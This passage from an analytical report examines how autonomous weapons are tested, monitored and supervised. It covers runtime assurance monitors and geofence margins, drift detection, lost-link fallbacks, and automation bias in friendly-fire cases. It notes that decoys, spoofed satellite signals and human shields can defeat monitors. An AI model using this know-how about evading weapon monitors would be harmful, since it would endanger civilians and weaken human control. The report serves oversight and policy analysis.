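Changing the recognition model puts its earlier test results in doubt. If the manufacturer sends a retrained model every two weeks and each one needs 1,500 fresh trials, the testers must fly 780 times a year to keep re-establishing the 0.2%. They could replay recorded pictures at almost no cost, but developers who see the results and adjust the model will gradually fit it to those pictures, and the trials will stop being a fair sample. Testers can slow this by keeping some pictures secret from the developers and replacing them regularly.

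How much of the test evidence remains valid after an update depends on what the update changed. A new map display does not affect the recognition results, though it may affect the crew. Retraining the recogniser resets the count of clean trials to zero. If the area check is in a separate module that the update does not change, the evidence for it remains valid, though testers still need to check that it works with the recogniser. Mako mentions that rapid updates over a radio link make it hard to keep the records for a legal review current.

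A review can become outdated even when a system's code stays the same, because operators may find new uses for the system. Project Maven, the forerunner of the Maven Smart System, began as a tool for analysing video. Assaad and Dorsey recount how operators experimented with it and started using it for targeting, which the original review may not have covered. They consider a single review before deployment no longer sufficient for systems whose code or use changes.

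A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 covers code written by AI tools, which is one source of frequent change. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction treats such code as unverified and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Pentagon organisations must also confirm that an AI system meets its performance benchmarks before deployment and keep monitoring them in use. Human approval is a sound rule for code that people can read, but when a change consists of new values for a model's internal numbers, the approver can't assess it by reading and depends on somebody having rerun the tests.

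### Do the purchasing rules ask for this evidence?

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software in short cycles of development and delivery. They had no access to real programmes and used two invented ones. The first combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person, who decides. The second is conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights from known data about aircraft, weather and airspace.

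They took both through the planning phase, before the expensive development work begins, and compared what each programme office would need with what the pathway and its related guidance tell it to do. They rated the guidance "Explicit" where it gave a direct requirement, a named role or a trigger for a decision. "Partial" meant relevant guidance too vague to apply consistently, and "Absent" meant nothing useful. The targeting programme received these ratings:

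| Concern | Rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Partial | No minimum standard for recording where data came from or how good the labels are |
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in separate guidance |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No clear duty to link each release to its data, model and settings |
| Updates and upkeep | Partial | No standard triggers for retraining or fresh authorisation |
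| Human oversight | Partial | No required oversight plan or dedicated review |

The flight planner needed little beyond the ordinary rules, which suggests that the gaps are related to AI and not just general vagueness. Lugo and Davis found plenty of high-level policy about accountability and keeping people in charge, but no fixed point in the pathway at which someone must verify that a person will be technically able to supervise and override the system. A programme could endorse every principle and still enter development with no working design for the override. They also warn that an office may treat a materially changed model as a routine software release and skip the tests it needs.

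One of the two authors, who has worked in defence acquisition, made all the ratings alone, so nobody knows whether a second expert would have agreed. The study also rates documents rather than what offices do in practice. An experienced office may do far more than the pathway requires, and a hurried one may never find the separate guidance behind the "Explicit" rating for testing. Still, the finding on oversight is easy to check against the documents, and requiring one more plan would be a simple fix.

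### The Pentagon's test office

A programme office that wants to deliver on time has reasons to interpret its own test results favourably. Congress created an independent office under a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals that included malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam. The services run their own tests, while this office sets policy and oversees the major programmes. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the office's statute, the services must report their results to the Director, admit the office's observers on request and give the office access to their records, test data and simulation information. The Director reports to Congress every year.

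The office still has those powers but far fewer people to use them. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut to 30 civilian posts from 126 authorised, of which 106 were filled. The breakdown by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to a lower starting figure of 89 posts, and shows 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Land warfare went from 19 posts to 5, while the cyber assessment team fell from 10 to 5 and then returned to 9. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025.

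In the memo ordering the cuts, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. In a speech that November, he was more frank about the tradeoff, saying "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). The argument has some merit, since troops who wait two years for a tested drone may have to fight without one in the meantime.

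In a letter released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained that by May 2026 the department had produced no analysis to justify the cuts. They also cited a new law that requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its duties. The remaining staff told GAO's auditors that they had more programmes to cover, sometimes in fields they did not know, and that electronic warfare was a particular gap. The end of a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

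The staff who told GAO this had just lost most of their colleagues, so they were hardly neutral. Some programmes left the oversight list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing, and GAO identified no weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault because of the cuts. The lack of a known case is only slightly reassuring, because the risk GAO describes is that nobody will document shortfalls.

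The staff worry most about fast-track programmes, and told GAO that the services might use them to avoid operational tests. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 projects on the Pentagon's rapid prototyping and fielding route were on the oversight list. The office has also removed its annual reports from public view. An official explained that adversaries could use AI to compile a profile of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is reasonable for detailed results, because an enemy can exploit a single known flaw in a recognition model. It is a poor reason to withdraw reports that had been public for years, and Warren and Norcross note that the law already requires an unclassified version for Congress.

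Much of the judging of autonomous weapons may move elsewhere. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a Senate bill would make the commander of a proposed robotics command the main operational test authority for such systems. In October 2026, Owen West and Max Strasiser set out plans for Project Agincourt, a Pentagon initiative to adopt autonomous systems faster. In a letter quoted by MeriTalk, they wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." Combat solves the problem of finding a representative enemy, but it is a poor way to measure false alarms, because a burnt-out lorry looks much like a burnt-out launcher from the air and often nobody goes to check.

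## What can monitoring detect and stop while a system is operating?

Once the twenty munitions are in the air, it is too late for testing. If one heads for the edge of its square or starts to dive at a bus, software or a person has to notice and act within seconds. Software can do this well when a simple instrument measures the danger, as an altimeter measures height, but it does much worse when it has to understand what is on the ground.

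### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Runtime assurance lets a simple, checked monitor take control from a complex, unchecked controller when the system is about to break a limit. It has four parts. The complex controller flies the munition, and nobody has proved it safe. The monitor reads position, speed and heading many times a second. The backup controller can perform only one or two manoeuvres, such as a turn followed by circling, which engineers have verified in advance. The switch determines which controller's commands reach the munition's control surfaces.

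In each cycle, the complex controller proposes a command. The monitor predicts where the munition would be a moment later under that command, then simulates the backup manoeuvre from that point. If the whole manoeuvre stays within the limits, the command goes through. If not, the switch sends the backup's command instead. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that a munition that starts in a safe state never enters one from which the backup would fail, because the monitor tests the backup from each predicted state before letting the munition go there.

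This guarantee does not depend on how the complex controller works, so a manufacturer could retrain the controller every two weeks without verifying the monitor again. The limits that the monitor enforces would then need much less retesting.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the design, known as the Simplex architecture, to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*. In 2001 Lui Sha described it as "using simplicity to control complexity". Later versions relax the requirement that the backup be simple. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup, so even a neural network could propose the escape manoeuvre. If a proposal fails the check, the system can follow the last one that passed.

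Designers also have to choose when the complex controller gets control back. If it returns as soon as the danger has passed, a munition whose complex controller keeps steering toward the boundary will switch rapidly between the two controllers. A latched design avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a further condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or an operator giving permission. Other designs have no switch and instead pick the safe command closest to the one the complex controller proposed, which gives smoother flight but needs more computing power.

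### Switching while recovery is still possible

Runtime assurance works only if the switch happens while the backup can still recover. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can save it. A vehicle at distance d from an obstacle, moving at speed v and able to brake at a rate a, is safe only if

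v² ≤ 2ad.

With good brakes (8 metres per second squared), the car needs about 125 metres.

The same reasoning sets the trigger for a geofence, a boundary on a map that an aircraft's software keeps it from crossing. Suppose a munition flies straight at the northern edge of the square at 50 metres a second. Reading the sensors, computing the answer and moving the control surfaces take 1.5 seconds in total, and the munition's tightest turn has a radius of 200 metres. It covers 75 metres during the delay, and the turn carries it another 200 metres north before it is flying parallel to the edge. The monitor must therefore act at least

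50 × 1.5 + 200 = 275 metres

before the boundary. If the munition simply continues the turn, it flies in a circle inside the square and can wait there.

A fixed margin of 275 metres on all four sides would put 11% of the square off limits. A monitor that takes heading into account can use a smaller margin at times, since a munition approaching the edge at 30 degrees needs only about 64 metres. A tailwind of 10 metres a second raises the distance needed for a head-on approach to about 357 metres, because it pushes the munition north throughout the delay and the turn. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee based on a model of the aircraft no longer holds if the real aircraft behaves very differently, so designers have to add room for wind and for errors in the measured position. A margin of this size does not protect against the false satellite signals that can also fool the area check.

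The calculation also shows how late anyone can abort an attack. If a munition dives vertically at the same speed and pulls out with the same delay and radius, the last chance to abort comes 275 metres above the ground, 5.5 seconds before impact. Below that height, a supervisor or a monitor might still disarm the warhead but could not keep the munition from hitting the ground.

### The record of automatic ground-collision avoidance

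Some of the strongest evidence for runtime assurance comes from crewed fighters. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

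In Auto GCAS, the unchecked controller was the pilot. The system predicts the path of its own recovery manoeuvre, compares it with a stored map of the terrain, and acts when the path is about to meet the ground. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, behind doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot had said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study of what pilots would accept, pilots flew at the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

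The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system, Auto GCAS, with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. Neither page is dated, so the difference may only mean that Lockheed Martin counted later. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and the laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes.

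These organisations developed the system together, and a count of saves leaves out the times it acted wrongly or too late. Even so, a dozen recovered aircraft are much better evidence than a simulation. The task is also unusually easy, because terrain stays where the map shows it and pulling up is nearly always the right response. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* notes that the system relies on GPS as well as the terrain database, so jamming could make the task harder.

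### What the aircraft standard demands

The standards body ASTM International published the first edition of its runtime assurance standard, F3269, in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents runtime assurance as an "alternative to design-time assurance" for functions that engineers cannot certify in the usual way. One of its worked examples is an autopilot based on machine learning.

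Nagarajan and colleagues, who describe the draft of that edition, set out two rules. The monitor, the switch and the backup must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. Each condition in which the complex function operates must also have a monitor that can detect the function's misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must develop it or forbid operation in that condition.

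Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, reports that American companies are building monitors aligned with F3269 into their combat software. He sees runtime assurance as a concrete way to meet the legal expectation that a weapon be predictable and controllable. This is a fair claim about where an aircraft flies, but a legal reviewer also needs to know what the aircraft will attack.

The second rule would be awkward to apply to the munitions' recognition software, where misbehaviour means flagging a bus as a launcher. If no monitor can detect that mistake, the rule would forbid the software to operate wherever there are buses. ASTM wrote F3269 to keep aircraft within bounds, not for targeting, so nobody has to apply the rule this way. But the rule is sensible, and it would have much the same effect as the ICRC's advice to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians.

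### Why a monitor cannot check who is a civilian

A simple monitor can check position and speed because cheap instruments measure them directly. Software has to infer civilian status from pictures and their context, which is the task that made the main recognition software too complex to verify. A monitor for civilian status would therefore be a second recognition system, as opaque as the first, and it would also need to be checked.

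A second system can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. If two recognisers each wrongly flag 0.2% of ordinary vehicles and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag only four in a million. But recognisers trained on similar pictures tend to be wrong about the same vehicles. If the second recogniser repeats half of the first one's errors, requiring both to agree only halves the wrong flags.

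A monitor checking for civilian status or surrender also lacks the warning distance that makes a geofence possible. A munition approaches a geofence's boundary gradually, so the monitor can act 275 metres before the munition reaches it. But a soldier is protected as soon as he surrenders, and if the munition is only 200 metres above him at that point, it could not pull out in time even if the monitor recognised the surrender perfectly.

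Designers could instead use a simpler check, such as having the munition abort whenever its camera shows a person within 50 metres of the target. Detecting a person is easier than judging whether that person is a civilian. But the rule would protect an enemy crew as well as a farmer, it would miss passengers inside a bus, and an enemy who learned of it could prevent strikes by posting a few people beside every launcher.

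### Unfamiliar inputs and faulty instruments

Another kind of monitor checks whether the recognition software is working on pictures unlike those it was trained on. Before it gives an answer, the software turns each picture into a long list of numbers. Engineers can store these lists for the training pictures and have the monitor measure how far each new list is from the nearest stored ones. If the distance is above a threshold, the munition is not allowed to dive.

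Such a monitor is most useful against dust, snow, smoke or a damaged lens. In the earlier dust example, the software flagged 8 launchers and about 20 other vehicles. If the monitor rejected 90% of the dusty pictures, about one launcher and two other vehicles would remain. There would be far fewer wrong strikes, but most of the remaining targets would still be wrong, because dust covers both kinds of vehicle and the monitor cannot separate correct flags from incorrect ones. The sudden run of rejections is the more valuable signal, and it should prompt the supervisor to stop the whole attack.

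A monitor that flags unfamiliar images does not reliably catch errors. It might flag a real launcher in a new paint scheme even when the system has identified it correctly. It can also miss a good plywood decoy, which looks familiar because its makers copied a launcher. This kind of monitor therefore protects better against errors caused by weather than against an enemy's deliberate deception.

Checks on the instruments are simpler. Hobbs and colleagues describe monitors that look for missing heartbeat signals, which working components send at regular intervals, and for readings outside a reasonable range. A munition flying at 50 metres a second cannot move three kilometres in one second, so such a jump in its satellite position indicates a fault or a false signal. This check would miss an enemy shifting the reported position by only two metres a second. Detecting that would require comparing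 the position with an independent source, such as onboard motion sensors or landmarks below.

A monitor also needs rules for when not to act. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed. Otherwise, a faulty navigation unit might cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and fly it into the ground.

### Drift across many engagements

Some problems show up only across many attacks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which can stop or correct single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for changes in a system's behaviour over many tasks. For weapons, systemic oversight is slow and costly.

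Suppose a force expects 2% of a weapon's engagements to be wrongful, far below the munitions' 20% rate at their strict setting. Then a change, perhaps in the enemy's vehicles or the season, raises the rate to 6%. A standard way to detect this is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised during the Second World War. The test updates a score after each engagement and stops once the evidence is strong enough.

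The score starts at zero. Each wrongful engagement adds ln(0.06/0.02), or about 1.10, and each rightful one subtracts about 0.042, because ln(0.94/0.98) ≈ −0.042. For a 5% chance each of a false alarm and a missed change, the alarm goes off when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, and the test gives the all-clear at −2.94.

If the true rate is 6%, the score rises by an average of 0.0267 per engagement. The average final score is 0.9 × 2.94, since 95% of tests end at the upper limit and 5% at the lower one. The average number of engagements is therefore about

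(0.9 × 2.94) / 0.0267 ≈ 99.

About six of those 99 engagements will be wrongful. If the rate is still 2%, the test needs about 140 engagements on average to end.

Ninety-nine engagements is about five times the number of munitions in the example. Even if the commander learned the outcome of all twenty strikes, and the rate of wrongful strikes had tripled, the chance of an alarm after one mission would be only about 4%. A test designed to detect a larger change, such as a jump from 2% to 20%, would need roughly ten engagements.

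The calculation also assumes that somebody finds out what each strike hit, which in war often happens late or not at all. If a force learns the outcome of one strike in five, it needs about 500 strikes to detect the rise to 6%, and about 30 of those strikes will be wrongful. The strikes with known outcomes are also unlikely to be a representative sample, because strikes are easier to inspect when they are near a road that troops later use or when they bring journalists to the site.

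A force can get an earlier but weaker warning by counting flags, which requires no knowledge of outcomes. In dust, the strict setting produces about 28 flags where the commander expected 10. Thirty real launchers in clear air would produce nearly as many (about 26), so the commander can conclude only that either the software or the square differs from what they had assumed. That is a good reason to look again before attacking. But if each munition dives as soon as it flags a vehicle, most will be gone by the time the count looks odd. The commander could avoid this by having the munitions make one pass to count flags before any may attack.

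### Lost links and safe fallbacks

A monitor is useful only if the system has a safe action to switch to. Hobbs and colleagues suggest stopping for ground vehicles and drones that can hover, and circling for aircraft that have to keep moving. Circling is temporary, since the battery or fuel will run out. For a German cargo-drone project, Nagarajan and colleagues describe a geofence that ends the flight if the drone crosses it, which keeps the drone from reaching a populated area. Ending the flight is reasonable over empty fields, but a munition with a live warhead over a town cannot come down as harmlessly.

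The munitions need a fallback as soon as jamming cuts their link to the supervisor, so the commander must choose one before launch.

| Fallback | Whom it helps | Whom it may endanger |
|---|---|---|
| Keep attacking | Troops within range of the launchers | People whom the supervisor would have spared |
| Hold fire and circle | People in the square | Those troops, and anyone underneath when the battery runs out |
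| Fly back to the launch site | People in the square | The launch crew and people along the route |
| Dive into a spot chosen as empty | Most people in the square | Anyone who has since moved there |

The most defensible plan is for the munitions to hold fire and circle for a few minutes in case the link returns, then dive into the chosen spot. But an enemy can defeat the whole attack with a jammer, so commanders will be tempted to let the munitions keep attacking. That would remove the supervisor just when the enemy is interfering with the system.

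Holding fire is much less safe for a defensive weapon. If a ship's Phalanx gun stops shooting while missiles are approaching, sailors may die. A better fallback might be a narrower setting that lets the gun engage only fast objects heading straight for the ship. Similarly, a driverless lorry that stops in an ambush can trap the convoy behind it.

Fallbacks can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues discuss an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence. One experimental design deals with the most critical danger first, so it may cross the geofence while avoiding the ground. An aborted dive near the edge of the square could likewise carry a munition over the neighbouring village. Designers can combine the monitors to find a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but Hobbs and colleagues say that this greatly increases cost and development time.

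### The 2026 trials of drone wingmen

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Their trials are the most visible recent test of combat autonomy under supervision, but most public information about them comes from the companies selling the aircraft and software.

In February 2026, a YFQ-42A made by General Atomics flew with Sidekick, mission software from Collins Aerospace. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* reports that an operator on the ground sent commands, which the aircraft carried out for more than four hours. The flight showed that one company's software could control another company's aircraft through the government-owned interface. Collins's account, in Defence Industry Europe's *Collins Aerospace tests Sidekick autonomy software in YFQ-42A flight*, adds that the test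 paired the drone with crewed fighters and refers to greater weapon effectiveness. Mako's description of the flight mentions neither crewed fighters nor a weapon, so the greater weapon effectiveness is best read as a hope for the programme.

Northrop Grumman tested software from several companies on an aircraft called Talon IQ. During a three-hour flight on 15 April, control passed between programs from Northrop Grumman, Applied Intuition and Accelint. McDonald (2026), in *Northrop Grumman completes eighth mission autonomy test flight, proving mid-flight software swap*, reports that this was the eighth such test. Wolfe (2026), in *With an Eye To CCA Increment 2, Talon IQ Conducts Test Flight*, describes an earlier flight in which the companies said Shield AI's Hivemind software flew patrol and "target engagement maneuvers". The aircraft is a crewed jet, according to heise online's *Northrop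 Grumman switches to different AI autonomy systems in flight*, so a pilot could presumably have taken over.

Runtime assurance depends on being able to switch programs in flight, which these swaps demonstrated. But it also requires a monitor that detects when a program is failing and hands control to a simpler, verified backup in time. Northrop Grumman's press release, carried by EDR Magazine's *Northrop Grumman’s Talon IQ swaps autonomy skills in flight* (2026), calls the swap flawless and presents the flights as proof that the software is ready for the company's next aircraft. Eight flights are too few to prove that, because even if all eight went perfectly, the failure rate could be as high as 31% per flight, by the same 95% standard used for the recognition tests.

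Another YFQ-42A flight ended in a crash shortly after take-off on 6 April. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of weight and centre of gravity. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026), the company's president says the fault was in a newly designed autopilot. Flights resumed in May after a joint investigation with the Air Force and a software change, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026).

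The cause matters for runtime assurance because a monitor needs the aircraft's weight and balance to predict whether a recovery will succeed. If it took those figures from the faulty autopilot, it could approve a manoeuvre the aircraft could not fly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *General Atomics CCA Crashes in California, Test Flights Paused*, a company spokesman said after the crash that procedures and safeguards had worked. They may well have kept people out of danger, although they did not save the aircraft.

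## How well do human supervisors catch and correct errors?

A missile that a ship's radar detects at 20 km arrives in about 67 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, and in about 29 seconds at 700. The crew has less time than that to decide, because their interceptor must meet the missile before it reaches the ship. Suppose the interceptor flies at 1,000 metres a second and must meet the missile at least 5 km away. The slower missile reaches that distance after 50 seconds and the faster one after about 21, and the interceptor takes 5 seconds to get there. The crew therefore has at most 45 seconds to see the track, judge it and fire if the missile is the slower one, and about 16 seconds if it is the faster one.

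If each of the twenty loitering munitions requests a decision every five minutes, their supervisor has an average of 15 seconds for each request. But the requests will not be evenly spaced. If they arrive at random and each decision takes 12 seconds, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 24 seconds before the supervisor looks at the picture. The munition flies 1.2 km in that time, and the vehicle that prompted the request may have turned off the road.

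ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defensive weapons. The five-second minimum is not based on an experiment. That may be enough time for a supervisor to identify a vehicle as a bus, but not to find out who lives in a nearby house.

Supervision can mean approving each engagement before it happens, vetoing one the system has already started, or noticing that the system as a whole is going wrong. A person may do one of these well and another badly, and the evidence for each is different.

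### Approving each engagement

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the battery's radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar, heading straight for the battery. The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired.

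The Patriot system misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its software used very broad criteria, based on such missiles from all over the world, and the aircraft's descent towards its base matched them. The Tornado didn't reply to the identification signal because its identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

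The inquiry noted that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. An American investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures. The case is often cited as an example of automation bias, which the training encouraged. But a more sceptical crew would have had little basis for doubting the computer's classification, because the one independent check available to them supported it.

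The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made nearly the opposite mistake in July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's inquiry gives a less clear-cut account. The ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a transponder code of the kind airliners use, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them and took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Aegis had the right readings, but the crew still had to interpret them, and a human check like this can add errors as well as remove them.

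Inquiries like these cannot show how often people catch errors, because nobody investigates when a crew correctly decides not to fire. Experiments can measure this, though under much gentler conditions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten aircraft. After most answers, they received a randomly right or wrong recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer.

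Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They think a little knowledge produced too much confidence. That is plausible, but the figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, which a decision aid is meant to produce.

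Kahn and two colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians.

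This is an encouraging result for armies, and one of the few with real numbers from military participants. It does have some weaknesses:

- The civilians got only 52% right in untimed practice rounds, about what they would get by tossing a coin, while the cadets got 77%. Somebody who can't do the task has good reason to accept advice. The analysis adjusted for practice scores and the gap remained, but it is hard to adjust fully for one group barely understanding the exercise.
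- The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three years in which AI tools had become far more familiar.
- Participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice. A Patriot operator sees the computer's symbol first, and so has no earlier judgment of his or her own to compare it with.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, and treat this as a sign of aversion to algorithms. The figure looks misleading because it probably includes many people who already had the right answer. It is a share of all the easier AI trials, and the advice was correct in only about half of those, so it would otherwise mean that people rejected roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations.

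In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that officers had spent about 20 seconds checking each person the Lavender software proposed as a target in Gaza, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

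Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the Washington Post, think the accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had decided to accept. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that in Gaza and Iran, humans have often had only nominal power to approve or reject each target, though it relies heavily on investigative journalism for this claim. It cites the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey's figure that only about 90% of the targets identified in Gaza were legitimate.

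If each review took 20 seconds and 10% of proposed targets were wrong, both of which are disputed, an officer working without a break would review 180 targets an hour, 18 of them wrong. Checking only that a target was male would not catch any man who had been misidentified. The officers were not responding to incoming missiles, so if the reviews really were that short, it was because commanders allowed it.

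### Vetoing an engagement

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot will not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, had argued since the early 1990s that the Army should be cautious about the automatic mode.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Later in the war, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired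 a missile that destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

An operator can still abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board concluded that the officer had enough evidence to do so. Hawley attributes that conclusion to hindsight and thinks the reprimand the board recommended was unwarranted. To abort the missile, the officer had to realise while it was flying that an attack he had not meant to order was under way, and then find a reason to stop it.

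If the supervisor is too busy to respond, a munition that needs approval also won't attack, whereas one that attacks unless vetoed will. Suppose a munition of the second kind starts a vertical dive from 1,000 metres at 50 metres a second. It will hit the ground in 20 seconds and cannot pull out in the last 5.5, which leaves 14.5 seconds for a veto. A supervisor who has just begun a 12-second decision about another munition will have 2.5 seconds left for this one.

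The aircraft-sorting experiments provide little evidence about vetoes. They measured errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no alert prompts them. A supervisor who has to veto is at risk of this second kind of error. ARI argues that this kind of supervision turns into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. The F/A-18 shootdown fits that argument, but one case cannot show how often rubber-stamping happens.

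### Noticing that the whole system is going wrong

By 2003, the Army already knew that the Patriot made classification errors. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests had shown the system confusing one kind of target with another. Developers did not fully fix the problem in later software. The findings also never reached operator training or procedures, so crews were expected to notice a fault that others in the Army had found but not told them about.

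Figures from the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, show how hard it would have been for Patriot operators to notice from a console that the system was mistaking friendly aircraft for missiles. In the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system had wrongly labelled just one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles.

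American Patriot units made eleven engagements, two of which (18%) destroyed friendly aircraft. That is a high error rate per engagement, but it amounts to only one friendly aircraft shot down in about 20,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot units in the theatre, a typical crew would have finished the war without an engagement, correct or mistaken. Only somebody with reports from every battery could have seen a pattern, and the board found the links between units too weak to give crews much idea of what others knew. This is one reason some researchers want people to monitor patterns rather than single decisions.

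Long quiet periods also make supervision harder. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." A more accurate system may not help, because people who have seen it be right many times reasonably expect it to be right again. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

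Commanders noticed a problem after the Tornado shootdown and changed their procedure, but the change did not prevent the second shootdown. The general problem has also persisted beyond the Patriot software of 2003. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both pilots ejected safely.

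### Training

Army investigators criticised the Patriot crews' training for emphasising rote drills over judgment. The Defense Science Board, quoted by Hawley, recommended practice on confusing scenarios containing "unbriefed surprises", and Hawley's team called for more expert crews. This advice is sensible because a crew that has never seen the system make a mistake in training has little reason to expect one in combat. But it came from analysing two disasters, not from testing whether better-trained crews catch more errors.

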